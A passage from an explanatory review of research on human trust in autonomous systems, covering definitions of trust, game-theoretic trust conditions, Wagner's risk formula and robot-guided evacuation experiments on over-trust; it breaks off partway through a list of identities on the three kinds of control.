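# Human trust in autonomous systems as a choice under interdependence: commitment, control and incentives

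## What does it mean to trust a machine?

Trust in automation is a research field between engineering and psychology that studies when and why people depend on machines that sense, decide and act with little human direction. People sometimes rely on these machines too much and sometimes too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that gave the field much of its vocabulary, describes pilots who did not take over while an autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. It also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost whatever benefit the controllers would have brought.

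Most researchers treat trust as an attitude and explain it by how reliable the machine seems. A smaller group treats trust as a choice under interdependence, a situation in which each party's outcome depends on the other's choice as well as its own. This group draws on social psychology and on game theory, the mathematics of such situations. Both approaches can describe a driver on a motorway who is deciding whether to let her car drive itself or to keep driving. She is the trustor, the party who decides whether to trust. The car, or the company behind it, is the trustee, whose conduct then affects what happens to her.

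### Three definitions

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, 1995) had colleagues and managers in mind when they defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". The trustor expects the other party to do something that matters to her, and she is willing to be vulnerable "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". To measure the driver's trust under this definition, a researcher would ask her before the journey how willing she is to let the car take her home while she reads.

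Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual vulnerable. This attitude can be measured with a questionnaire on how far a driver agrees that the car will get her home safely and how she feels about it. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, start from this definition and one other but define trust as a belief. The trustor has put something at risk and believes that the trustee will act so as to reduce that risk. This belief can be measured as a probability. For example, the driver might put the chance that the car copes with tonight's traffic at 97%. Wagner and his colleagues made the change for practical reasons. They wanted a definition that a robot could compute with, and "risk" and "belief" already had formal meanings, while "vulnerability"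 did not.

These measures can give different results for the same driver. She may stand by her estimate of 97 in 100 and hand over control on an empty road, yet refuse with a child in the back seat. She may also accept the figure and still feel uneasy. Lee and See borrow a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Wagner and colleagues define trust as a belief, Lee and See as an attitude, and Mayer as an intention. Their disagreement is therefore largely about which stage to measure. The choice still matters, because other influences enter at every stage.

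A harder problem is whether a car can be a trustee at all. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to cases where the trustor perceives the other party as acting with volition, and they denied that predictability is enough. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees willing to bring him bad news. Philosophers often go further and require that the trustee be able to betray. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reviews the resulting dispute. Some philosophers hold that a system without consciousness or responsibility cannot betray anyone, so it is a confusion to speak of trusting it, while others adapt theories of trust to fit AI. The game-theoretic models avoid much of this dispute because they define "betrayal" only as the trustee taking the action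 that leaves a trusting party worse off, regardless of the trustee's mental states, if any.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting the system act. A driver who hands over control relies on the car whether or not she trusts it. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it, but don't because they lack the time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the choice. A driver might also rely on a car she thinks poorly of because she is too tired to drive.

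Wagner and colleagues observed this mismatch in an experiment. They asked people recruited online to find their way out of a simulated maze, offering a cash bonus for speed and an optional robot guide. After the robot had led them badly, participants tended to report less trust in it, but they kept following it in the next round. The researchers concluded from their comments that a poor guide had seemed better than none. Anyone who had recorded only the participants' behaviour would have mistaken it for trust, so Wagner and colleagues count a choice as trust only if the trustor recognises that she has an alternative. Baltes and colleagues find the same mistake in software engineering, where some studies equate trust in an AI assistant with the rate at which programmers accept its code, although many programmers doubt the accuracy of these tools and use them anyway.

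Calibration is the match between how much someone trusts a system and how trustworthy it is, which Lee and See judge by the system's capabilities. By that standard, a driver over-trusts her car when her trust exceeds what it can do, and distrusts it when her trust falls short. Over-trust can lead to misuse, as with the crew of the *Royal Majesty*, and distrust can lead to disuse, as in the paper mills. Lee and See also measure resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If a software update halves the car's errors and the driver's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or occasion. Suppose the driver has to take over once in ten thousand miles of open motorway and once in every twenty miles of roadworks. If she rates her trust in the car at eight out of ten for both, her rating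 may be about right on average, but it is of little use to her at the roadworks.

### Competence, good faith and control

A rating of eight out of ten could reflect either or both of the two kinds of trust that researchers on human-robot interaction commonly distinguish. *Performance-based* trust is confidence that the system works reliably. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) describes *relation-based* trust as confidence that the system respects the person and will not deceive or harm them. Lee and See cite a similar distinction made in 1983 by the sociologist Bernard Barber, who separated the expectation of technically competent performance from the expectation that others will put our interests before their own. A car that drove flawlessly but sold data on its driver's movements to her insurer could earn the first kind of trust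 but not the second. In care homes, according to the 2026 paper, the two are inseparable in practice, because residents will not welcome an accurate but opaque robot and will ignore a friendly one that does not work. That is a reason to want both in a product, but they are still different things, and an experiment that varies only a machine's error rate mainly tests performance-based trust.

Mayer's definition ends with a clause about trusting irrespective of the ability to monitor or control, which is missing from Lee and See's definition and from many later definitions of trust in robots. This is likely because people who operate automation can usually watch it and take over, and researchers want to know when they do, so a definition that set monitoring aside would have suited their work poorly. Many philosophers hold a view that conflicts with Mayer's. Baltes and colleagues report it as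 the view that a person who monitors another can be disappointed by them but not betrayed, so close monitoring rules out trust. On this view, a driver who keeps her eyes on the road and her hands an inch from the wheel does not yet trust the car, whereas on Mayer's definition she may trust it fully or hardly at all, because her ability to grab the wheel does not determine how much she trusts it.

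Leaving the clause out obscures differences in how much control people have over a machine. Wagner and colleagues point out that an operator who can interrupt a robot is in a very different position from someone following a robot out of a building in an emergency, who can only choose whether to follow it. A driver with a steering wheel and a passenger in a car without one differ in much the same way. The interdependence models reintroduce control as a quantity by measuring how much each party's choice changes the outcome.

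### Trust as a move in a game

Those models start from a payoff table, which lists what each party gains or loses under each combination of choices. The economist David Kreps devised a small one for trust, and *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) gives its numbers. They can apply to the driver if she decides whether to subscribe to hands-off driving, and the company then decides, out of her sight, whether to test each software update thoroughly or to skimp.

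| | Company tests (honours trust) | Company skimps (betrays trust) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver subscribes (trusts) | Driver 10, company 10 | Driver −5, company 15 |
| Driver declines | Driver 0, company 0 | Driver 0, company 0 |

The driver moves first and cannot take her choice back. Game theorists solve such a game by starting with the last move. Once she has subscribed, the company gets 10 by testing and 15 by skimping, so a company that cares only about its own payoff skimps. The driver foresees this and declines, because subscribing would give her −5 and declining gives her 0. This pair of choices is the self-interested prediction, which game theorists call the subgame perfect equilibrium. Both parties get 0, though each would have got 10 if she had subscribed and the company had tested.

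The prediction of no trust depends on the company gaining 15 from skimping. If a regulator's fine cut that gain to 5, the company would do better to test, and the driver, foreseeing 10, would subscribe. The prediction therefore holds only under temptation, the condition that the trustee gains more by betraying trust than by honouring it. Economists usually build temptation into their trust games, but whether it exists between a driver and a carmaker, whose sales suffer when its cars crash, is an empirical question. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* notes that the same orthodox theory also allows for trust between self-interested players who expect to meet again.

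The driver may also be unsure what the company will do. If she puts the chance of proper testing at *p*, subscribing is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) to her on average, which is more than zero when *p* is above the break-even probability of one third. This connects the game to Wagner's definition, because her belief about the testing now determines whether she subscribes, at least if she cares only about the average.

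### What people do in trust games

People trust others far more than they would if they expected everyone to be selfish. The standard test is the investment game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. Two anonymous strangers get $10 each. The first may send any part of it to the second, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second may send back any amount or none. A selfish receiver would keep everything, so a sender who expects a selfish receiver would send nothing. In the original experiment, senders sent 51.6% of their money on average and receivers returned about 90% of the amount originally sent, according to *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*.

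*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications of the trust game with more than 23,000 participants. According to *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024), senders in those studies gave an average of 50% of their money, and receivers returned 37% of what they had available. Kovacs and colleagues' own 7,236 participants, from representative samples in six rich countries, sent 60% and returned 34%, but the return rates are not directly comparable because the 34% counts the receiver's own endowment as available money. Results vary a good deal between studies. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, mentions averages from 31% to 76% sent and attributes about 40% of the variation in sending to differences in how experimenters ran the game.

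Whether these senders are over-trusting depends on the standard used, so a charge of over-trust means little unless it states one. They are over-trusting if judged by the payoffs, since a selfish receiver would return nothing. But they roughly break even if judged by what receivers actually return. When the experimenter triples the money and receivers return 37% of it, senders get back about $1.11 for each dollar sent.

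Not all of the sending expresses trust, either. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by James Cox in which some senders faced a receiver who could not return any money. These senders still gave $3.63 on average, against $5.97 in the ordinary game, which suggests that generosity accounts for about 60% of the usual transfer. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser found a tendency that would instead reduce sending, which they called betrayal aversion. They asked people for the lowest chance of a good outcome they would accept in a gamble, and people demanded better odds when a stranger's choice would decide the outcome than when a lottery would.

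It is unclear how much of this applies to the driver. She has no obvious wish to be generous to a car, and a software fault may or may not feel like betrayal. Her choice is also closer to yes or no, and Johnson and Mislin's earlier version excluded trust games with only those two options. Participants sent less when their counterpart was simulated, which is the only finding that directly concerns machines. The human averages are a poor baseline for trust in machines, though they are good evidence against the self-interested prediction.

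### Interdependence theory

Decades before these experiments, the social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley had worked out interdependence theory, under which such behaviour is unsurprising. They introduced it in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959) and developed it in *Interpersonal Relations* (1978). Like game theorists, they began with a payoff table, but they let the payoffs include such things as reputation or the pleasure of meeting another's needs, and they did not assume that people maximise their own gain. They also divided each party's payoffs according to whose choice controls them, and later models of trust in robots build on this division.

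Their other main claim is that people mentally reweight the payoffs in a table and respond to the result. In the table above, a company manager who counts the driver's payoff equally with the company's compares a total of 20 for testing with 10 for skimping, and tests. A manager who wants to keep the two payoffs close compares a gap of 0 for testing with 20 for skimping, and also tests. A driver who expects either kind of manager has good reason to subscribe, even though the monetary payoffs have not changed. The claim's weakness is that a theorist who is free to choose the weights can explain almost any decision after the event, so it is testable only if someone fixes or measures the weights beforehand.

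Alan Wagner brought the theory into research on human-robot trust in 2009, and Paul Robinette later took it up. In their 2018 article with Ayanna Howard, they keep the payoff table and the order of moves but drop the assumptions that the players know the game in advance and act from rational self-interest. They wanted a procedure a robot could run during an encounter to work out whether a person was trusting it and whether it should trust the person.

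## When does a situation call for trust, and do people then act as predicted?

To tell whether a person is trusting it, a robot needs a test it can apply to a payoff table. Some tables clearly do not involve trust. If the driver would have the same journey whatever the company did, she would have no reason to care whether it tests its updates. Game theorists and roboticists have each listed the conditions a table must meet to count as a trust situation. Their conditions are largely the same for the trustor but differ for the trustee.

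### Two lists of conditions

Both lists are easier to state with symbols. Let A be the trustor's payoff and B the trustee's. The first subscript is the trustor's choice (1 for trusting, 2 for declining) and the second is the trustee's (1 for honouring trust, 2 for betraying it). So A₁₂ is what the driver gets if she subscribes and the company skimps, which is −5 in Kreps's game. Game theorists usually give four conditions, and his game meets all of them.

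| Condition | Inequality | In plain words | Kreps's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A₁₂ < A₂₁ and A₁₂ < A₂₂ | The trustor does worse if betrayed than if she had declined | −5 < 0 |
| Improvement | A₁₁ > A₂₁ and A₁₁ > A₂₂ | She does better if the trustee honours her trust than if she had declined | 10 > 0 |
| Temptation | B₁₂ > B₁₁ | The trustee gains more by betraying trust than by honouring it | 15 > 10 |
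| Mutual gain | B₁₁ > B₂₁ and B₁₁ > B₂₂ | The trustee does better by honouring trust than if the trustor had declined | 10 > 0 |

Some game theorists do not require mutual gain. Most assume that the interaction ends if the trustor declines to trust, so the trustee's choice then affects neither party's payoff (A₂₁ = A₂₂ and B₂₁ = B₂₂).

Wagner reached his own list independently, by asking what his definition of trust implies about a payoff table. Wagner and Robinette, in *Towards Robots that Trust*, set out five conditions, all of them about the trustor:

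- Order: the trustee does not act before the trustor, so she cannot know its choice when she makes hers.
- Dependence: if she trusts, her payoff depends on what the trustee does. Formally, A₁₁ − A₁₂ > ε₁, where ε₁ is the smallest loss that would weigh with her.
- A safe alternative: if she declines, the trustee's conduct makes almost no difference to her. Formally, |A₂₁ − A₂₂| < ε₂, where ε₂ is the largest difference she would still regard as free of risk.
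- Ranking: honoured trust is better for her than declining, and declining is better than betrayed trust. Formally, A₁₁ > A₂₁ and A₂₂ > A₁₂, with both payoffs for declining lying between the other two.
- Belief: she puts the chance that the trustee will honour her trust above some threshold, p > k.

The ranking condition combines exposure and improvement. The thresholds are new, and they exclude situations with trivial stakes. Wagner and Robinette expect the thresholds to differ between people, with a more cautious trustor having a lower ε₁. They do not say how high k should be, but the break-even probability is an obvious candidate. When declining has a single payoff A₂, this probability equals (A₂ − A₁₂) / (A₁₁ − A₁₂), which is one third for the driver.

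The safe alternative looks like the most doubtful of the five conditions. Yosef Razin and Karen Feigh, two engineers who later rebuilt the model around Thibaut and Kelley's ideas, point out that people who decline to trust often still care how the trustee would have behaved. A driver who keeps control and crashes may regret it if the car would have avoided the crash. If she keeps control and the car turns out to be faulty, she feels vindicated. Razin and Feigh wrote 34 everyday scenarios for an experiment, and 11 of them implied that the trustor would be better off having declined an untrustworthy partner than a trustworthy one. They keep the ranking condition but do not require the payoff for declining to be the same whether or not the trustee is trustworthy.

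### Wagner's risk formula

The conditions identify a trust situation without settling what the trustor will do in it. For that, Wagner and colleagues borrow a standard definition of risk, which multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. When the trustee has only two options the sum has one term:

R = (A₁₁ − A₁₂) × (1 − p)

The risk R is the trustor's possible loss multiplied by the chance of betrayal, 1 − p. The loss is the difference between her payoffs when trust is honoured and when it is betrayed. She compares R with θ, which is described as her aversion to this kind of risk at this moment but works as a ceiling, so she should decline if R exceeds it. In Kreps's game the loss is 15, so a driver who puts the chance of skimping at 10% faces a risk of 1.5, and one who puts it at 60% faces a risk of 9.

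Their example is the trust fall, in which one person leans back and another catches her. Rusty nails on the ground instead of soft grass increase the potential loss, and a catcher who looks weak or inattentive makes a loss more likely. Someone whose last partner dropped her may judge the same fall riskier than a newcomer would.

However, the formula measures only the loss from the best outcome and leaves out the payoff for declining. Suppose declining used to get the driver 0, but a rival firm now offers her a journey worth 9. R stays the same, although declining is now almost as good as the best outcome of subscribing. A driver who maximised her expected payoff would subscribe when R was below A₁₁ − A₂, which is 10 without the rival and 1 with it. To match her behaviour, θ would have to change whenever her alternatives did, and it would then no longer describe her attitude to risk. Wagner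 and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not measure their participants' risk attitudes beforehand. Without such measurements, some value of θ can be found to fit almost any choice.

A small humanoid robot called NAO ran the procedure while playing the investor in a repeated investment game. At one point, its partner returned everything the robot was due. When the researchers had programmed the robot with the conditions for trust, it classified this as a trusting move and raised its investment, after which both sides earned 6 chips a round. Without the conditions, it didn't recognize the move, and the pair settled at 4 chips for the robot and 2 for the human. The experimenter played all ten partners himself, in costume and following fixed rules, so the test shows only that the software works, not how people behave.

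### Does trust require temptation?

Wagner's conditions put no limit on the trustee's payoffs, so relying on a partner who has every reason to behave well can still count as trust. Most game theorists would disagree. Even selfish players end up choosing the trusting action when the trustee has nothing to gain by betraying them, as with the regulator's fine. An experiment with those payoffs therefore could not show whether people trusted their partner or just worked out which choice gave them the higher payoff.

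Razin and Feigh side with Wagner. One piece of their evidence comes from 34 scenarios, which ranged from letting a stranger watch one's luggage to following a robot's guidance in a fire. They generated payoffs for each scenario at random, within whatever limits the story implied. In 7 of the 34, the story implied that the trustee would get a higher payoff from honouring trust than from betraying it. This evidence is modest, because Razin and Feigh wrote the stories and judged the implications themselves, and the other 27 stories left open which choice would benefit the trustee more. A game theorist could also reply that the seven are not trust situations, since the dispute is about whether trust requires a temptation to betray. The seven do show that two trust researchers thought it natural to include some cases without that temptation.

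Their other evidence is a correlation of −0.96 between temptation and the self-interested prediction that the trustor will trust. This correlation follows almost entirely from the definitions, because given exposure and improvement, a selfish trustor should trust if and only if there is no temptation. Razin and Feigh think game theorists contradict themselves by requiring temptation and then using a theory that almost never predicts trust when temptation is present. But it is not contradictory to study cases where a theory predicts no trust, since trust in those cases would count against the theory. The correlation does show, though, that if researchers study only tempted trustees, everyone who trusts will appear to over-trust by the standard of the payoffs.

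Perhaps trust is better called confidence when the trusted party has no temptation to betray it. Suppose the regulator's fine is in force and the company now loses by skimping. The driver can still be hurt, because the company might bungle its tests. But she no longer needs to believe that it would put her interests before its own, only that it knows its own interests and is competent. Performance-based trust still matters to her choice, and relation-based trust matters little. While the fine lasts, a driver who relies on the incentive and one who relies on the company's good faith appear to choose identically. If the government repealed the fine, the first driver should cancel her subscription, while the second would see no reason to.

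The distinction is real, but it does not show that the robotics models are wrong to drop the requirement that the trustee be tempted to behave badly. A guide robot in a burning building gains nothing by misleading people, so a definition that required temptation would exclude research on such robots and much of the other research on trust in machines. The drawback of dropping the requirement is that Wagner's *p* combines the chance that the trustee is able to behave well with the chance that it has reason to, which matters little for the robot but more for the company behind the car.

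### Do people see trust in the same places?

Wagner and Robinette tested whether people's use of the word "trust" matches the conditions for trust. They recruited 128 people online and gave each of them 12 short stories in which two characters, Alice and Bob, faced a situation involving an investment, a route or a hire. Each story set out the possible payoffs and ended with one character's decision. Participants then said whether that decision showed trust in the other character. In pilot studies, words like "invest" and "hire" had led some people to see trust regardless of the payoffs, so the researchers used vague wording about performing an action in the final versions.

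With twelve stories each, the participants made 1,536 judgements in total, as Wagner and Robinette report. The 2018 review by Wagner and colleagues gives 1,920 for the same study, apparently in error. The correlation between the conditions and the judgements was 0.592, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Overall, 77.4% of the judgements agreed with the conditions, but agreement varied a great deal with the kind of payoff table behind the story.

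| Payoffs in the story | Do the conditions call it trust? | Answers that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All the conditions on payoffs met | Yes | 92.8% |
| Every outcome equal | No | 83.3% |
| Only the trustor's choice matters, and trusting pays more | No | 78.1% |
| Only the trustor's choice matters, and declining pays more | No | 63.3% |
| Only the trustee's choice matters, and good conduct pays the trustor more | No | 35.9% |
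| Only the trustee's choice matters, and bad conduct pays the trustor more | No | 69.5% |
| Trusting pays off only if the trustee behaves badly | No | 62.0% |

People nearly always saw trust where the conditions were met. They also often saw it where the conditions were not met, sometimes inventing a backstory to explain odd payoffs, such as an investor profiting when the fund manager fails. Odd payoffs are a less likely explanation for the answers to stories in which the trustor's fate depended entirely on the other character and her own choice changed nothing. Under Wagner's model these stories involve no trust, but only 35.9% of answers agreed. One participant explained, "She is relying on Bob to perform well, whether she performs or not." The 2018 review reports 66% agreement for this kind of story, but in the original that is the figure for all the no-trust stories together.

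These participants were judging other people's decisions. In a follow-up, Wagner and Robinette put 120 people in a simulated maze, told them to act as if in an emergency, and offered them a robot guide. For some, walls hid the exit, and the researchers said that people with a good robot typically survived, people with a bad one typically didn't, and about half of those without a robot did. For the others, the exit was in plain view and the robot made no difference to survival. Afterwards, everyone said whether they had trusted the robot. The correlation between their answers and the conditions was 0.406.

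That figure needs care because Wagner and Robinette counted the conditions as met only if a person was in the walled maze and also chose the robot. Of the 50 people who met them, 74% reported trust, against 33% of the other 70. But those 70 included everyone who had turned the robot down, and they were likely to say they didn't trust it. Some of the correlation therefore reflects the link between using a robot and saying one trusts it, whatever the payoffs. Judging by the percentages given, about 42 people must have chosen the robot as a guide even though they could already see the exit.

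The quality of the robot's guidance was almost uncorrelated with whether participants said they had trusted it (a correlation of 0.067). Nine people said they had trusted a robot that headed away from a visible exit and then stopped. Wagner and Robinette suspect that participants gave the answer they thought acceptable. Participants may also have been describing how they felt when they chose the robot, before they had seen it move.

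### Money and survival

An experiment can show whether a robot's record matters only if people choose more than once. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two online experiments with two mazes each. The robot went straight to the exit, wandered before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. In one experiment, 106 people could earn a cash bonus of $1 per maze, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and was gone after 90. In the other, 129 people had 60 seconds to get out of a building and "survive".

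| | Money bonus | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot in the first maze | 84.9% | 69.8% |
| Fall in use after good guidance | 17% | 3% |
| Fall in use after bad guidance | 30% | 50% |
| Fall in stated trust after bad guidance | 53% | 53% |
| Correlation between use and stated trust, second maze | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Bad guidance reduced stated trust by the same amount in both experiments, but it reduced use of the robot much more in the emergency. With money at stake, 70% of the people the robot had guided badly chose it again, and the difference between them and people who were guided well was too small to rule out chance. The way the robot had failed made no detectable difference in either experiment.

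The emergency results are roughly what Wagner's formula predicts. After a failure, the chance of another one looks higher, R rises, and more people decline. Fewer people also chose the robot at the outset, and many of them said they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. The money results fit less well. The comments Robinette and colleagues tabulated give little support to Wagner and colleagues' view that people preferred a poor guide to none. Of the 20 people who went back to a failed robot without trusting it, 12 gave curiosity as the reason and only 2 said it did better than they would have done alone. Only about half of the participants ranked money as their main motive. The researchers' payoff table did not match the payoffs of many participants, for whom finding out what the robot would do next was worth more than a dollar.

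The two experiments differed in too many ways to show that survival, even pretend survival, makes people take risk more seriously than small sums do. Different people took part, the time limits differed, and the emergency robot had waving arms and a sign identifying it as an evacuation guide, while the other was a plain wheeled platform. Robinette and colleagues also concede that people sitting safely at home may not decide as they would in a fire.

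### Real smoke

The same group then staged an emergency in a real building. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment, and Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) gives more detail on the staging. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and did not tell them what the study was about. Each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which a hidden researcher steered, to a conference room. For some volunteers the robot went straight there, and for others it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several, it stopped moving and an experimenter told them that it had broken down.

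The volunteer then shut the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs, its white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The way the volunteer had come in was in the other direction and marked with exit signs.

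Wagner's framework predicted that people who had just watched the robot get lost would not follow it. In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed it, including the half who had seen it fail minutes before.

The published counts for all 42 volunteers differ slightly. Georgia Tech's account quotes Robinette as saying that all the volunteers followed the robot, which is true only of the main experiment. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), he says that 37 followed it, 2 waited beside it for further instructions, and 3 left by the marked exit. The 2018 review reports that 13 out of 13 followed a robot that had made no mistake, and that 27 out of 29 "followed or stood by" one that had. If all 13 in the no-mistake group followed, Robinette's figures mean that 26 of the other 29 followed or stood by, one fewer than in the review. Two of those 26 only stood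 by, so 24 out of 29 (83%) followed a robot that had failed.

The discrepancy of one person hardly matters. Subtracting the main experiment leaves 16 people in the additional studies, where the robot failed in other ways. Eleven of them followed it, a markedly lower share than in the main experiment. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some obeyed when it pointed them to a dark room blocked by furniture, and most did not go back the way they had come in. These groups are small. Even if one person in five were inclined to refuse a robot that had got lost, 13 volunteers in a row might still follow it about one time in eighteen.

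These people trusted the robot more than its record justified, since it had just lost its way. It is less clear that they trusted it too much given the payoffs, at least in the main experiment, because the robot was pointing to an actual exit.

Later studies have repeated parts of the result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm on 112 unsuspecting people and had a robot offer to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. They report that 95.28% followed. (That percentage fits 101 people out of 106, so a few may not have been counted.) This is good evidence that people follow robots in evacuations, but weaker evidence that they do so after seeing one fail, because the reported result does not depend on an earlier mistake. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*,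 a computer simulation, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd if it explained its directions. Wagner is an author of both papers, so it would be very useful for an independent group to repeat the smoke experiment and include the robot's early mistake.

### Why did they follow?

People may have dismissed the robot's mistake as irrelevant, since a robot that cannot find a conference room might still be able to find the fire exits. Most participants said that they had noticed the mistake, but they may not have thought it mattered. This explanation would reconcile the result with Wagner's formula, because the perceived chance of betrayal would have stayed low. It also fits the greater doubt people showed when the robot erred during the emergency. However, an earlier online experiment that Wagner and colleagues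 describe is evidence against it. There too the robot got lost on the way to a meeting room and an emergency followed, but far fewer people accepted its guidance after the mistake.

Participants may not have believed they were in danger. Several dismissed the risk as part of the experiment, and others said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. If so, they had little to lose, the dependence condition failed, and the corridor was not a trust situation. But people followed the robot whether or not they had found the emergency realistic, and online participants, who were in no danger, abandoned a failed robot in large numbers. Disbelief may therefore have contributed, but it cannot fully explain why people followed the robot.

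Wagner and colleagues put more weight on deference. They cite research suggesting that people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions, possibly because of stress hormones. The Georgia Tech team suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure". People also defer to robots in other settings. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot waited outside a locked university dormitory and asked to be let in. Groups admitted it about 70% of the time. Of the 15 people who recognised that it might be carrying a bomb, 13 still let it in.

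Nobody in the dormitory study was fleeing a fire, however. If people defer that readily on an ordinary day, stress hormones are not needed to explain why they defer in a fire. Nor is panic, since *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) describes evacuees as tending to form crowds and follow them in a calm and orderly way. But participants in the simulated evacuation were swayed by an explanation, which would not have happened if they accepted any instruction. Deference is probably part of the answer, but it seems to depend on the reasons people are given and the errors they can see.

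The remaining explanation is that participants did not realise they had a choice. Many said they had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost entirely at the robot. The procedures also support this explanation, because the online software asked people whether they wanted the robot's help, which reminded them that they could refuse, while the robot in the smoke-filled corridor pointed without anyone asking. That could explain why the same kind of mistake put people off online but not in the building, although the two settings differed in many other ways. The 2023 evacuation complicates this explanation, because there the robot offered to lead people and nearly all of them still went with it.

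In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe an experiment to separate these possibilities. Participants in virtual reality first tour a building with a robot, which reminds them that they may go anywhere and use any exit, and then asks them to lead the way out. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a simulated gunman attacks. It recommends hiding even though there are exits nearby, then tries to lead participants towards a distant exit near the gunman. For some participants, the robot instead powers down when the attack begins, which shows what people do without advice. The smoke experiment lacked this baseline because it compared robots that had erred with robots that hadn't. The headset also tracks where people look, so the researchers can check whether those who followed the robot had seen another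 way out. Holbrook and colleagues say that participants take the crisis seriously and behave much as people did in the earlier physical studies, but they give no figures.

They define over-trust as underestimating the harm that could come from following a robot, the chance that its advice is wrong, or both. These beliefs correspond to the loss and the probability in Wagner's formula. But the studies so far measure over-trust by whether people follow the robot, so evidence about the beliefs themselves is missing. Someone who follows because she has seen no other option may not have estimated either the harm or the chance of bad advice.

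On Wagner's model, a person who sees only the route the robot is pointing to relies on the robot without trusting it. Her payoff table has no row for declining, so she has nothing to compare with following the robot. Wagner and colleagues therefore leave open whether trust was involved in the corridor.

This defends the framework against an awkward result, but if researchers can always say that people who followed a failed robot saw no alternative, no amount of following could count against the prediction. The defence works only if researchers measure what people noticed and considered *before* they moved. Asking them afterwards whether they trusted the robot does not help much. In the smoke experiment, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they had trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that they were inferring their trust from what they had done. The participants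 who read about Alice and Bob were also willing to call it trust when the trustor's choice made no difference, so the model's idea of trust is narrower than the ordinary one on this point.

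## How do the models put numbers on commitment, control and cooperation?

In some of the stories about Alice and Bob, only the trustor's choice affected her payoff, and in others only the trustee's did. Most real situations combine both influences with a third, because what the trustor gains by trusting usually depends on what the trustee does. Thibaut and Kelley worked out how to measure all three from a payoff table. Wagner and Arkin (2011) used such tables to represent a robot's social interactions, and Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to Interdependence*, built a model of trust on the three measurements.

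### Three kinds of control

Own control is how much a party's choice changes its own payoff on average. In Kreps's game the driver gets 10 or −5, an average of 2.5, if she subscribes and 0 if she declines, so her own control is 2.5.

Partner control is how much the other party's choice changes her payoff on average. Her payoff averages 5 when the company tests its updates and −2.5 when it skimps on testing, so her partner control is 7.5.

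Joint control is how much her payoff depends on whether the two choices match. They match when she subscribes and the company tests, or when she declines and the company skimps. Her payoff averages 5 when the choices match and −2.5 when they don't, so her joint control is also 7.5.

The abbreviations in the formulas come from the older names: reflexive, fate and bilateral control.

| | Trustor | Trustee |
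|---|---|---|
| Own control (RC) | ½[(A₁₁ + A₁₂) − (A₂₁ + A₂₂)] | ½[(B₁₁ + B₂₁) − (B₁₂ + B₂₂)] |
| Partner control (FC) | ½[(A₁₁ + A₂₁) − (A₁₂ + A₂₂)] | ½[(B₁₁ + B₁₂) − (B₂₁ + B₂₂)] |
| Joint control (BC) | ½[(A₁₁ + A₂₂) − (A₁₂ + A₂₁)] | ½[(B₁₁ + B₂₂) − (B₁₂ + B₂₁)] |

For the company in Kreps's game, the formulas give own control of −2.5, partner control of 12.5 and joint control of −2.5. Positive own control favours trusting or honouring trust, and negative own control favours the opposite, so on average the company gains by skimping.

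Razin and Feigh call own control "commitment". They associate partner control with coercion, in which they include rewards as well as penalties, and joint control with cooperation. These names are interpretations of formulas that contain only payoffs.

Authors also differ on which party they assign partner control to. In Razin and Feigh's notation, the driver's partner control is the company's power over her. Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, assign it to the party that holds the power, so they would call it the company's partner control.

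### The conditions for trust, restated

Exposure and improvement, the two conditions on the trustor that game theorists and roboticists share, turn out to be a simple comparison between her three kinds of control. Let RC, FC and BC stand for the trustor's values. Adding and subtracting the formulas in pairs gives four identities:

- A₁₁ − A₂₁ = BC + RC
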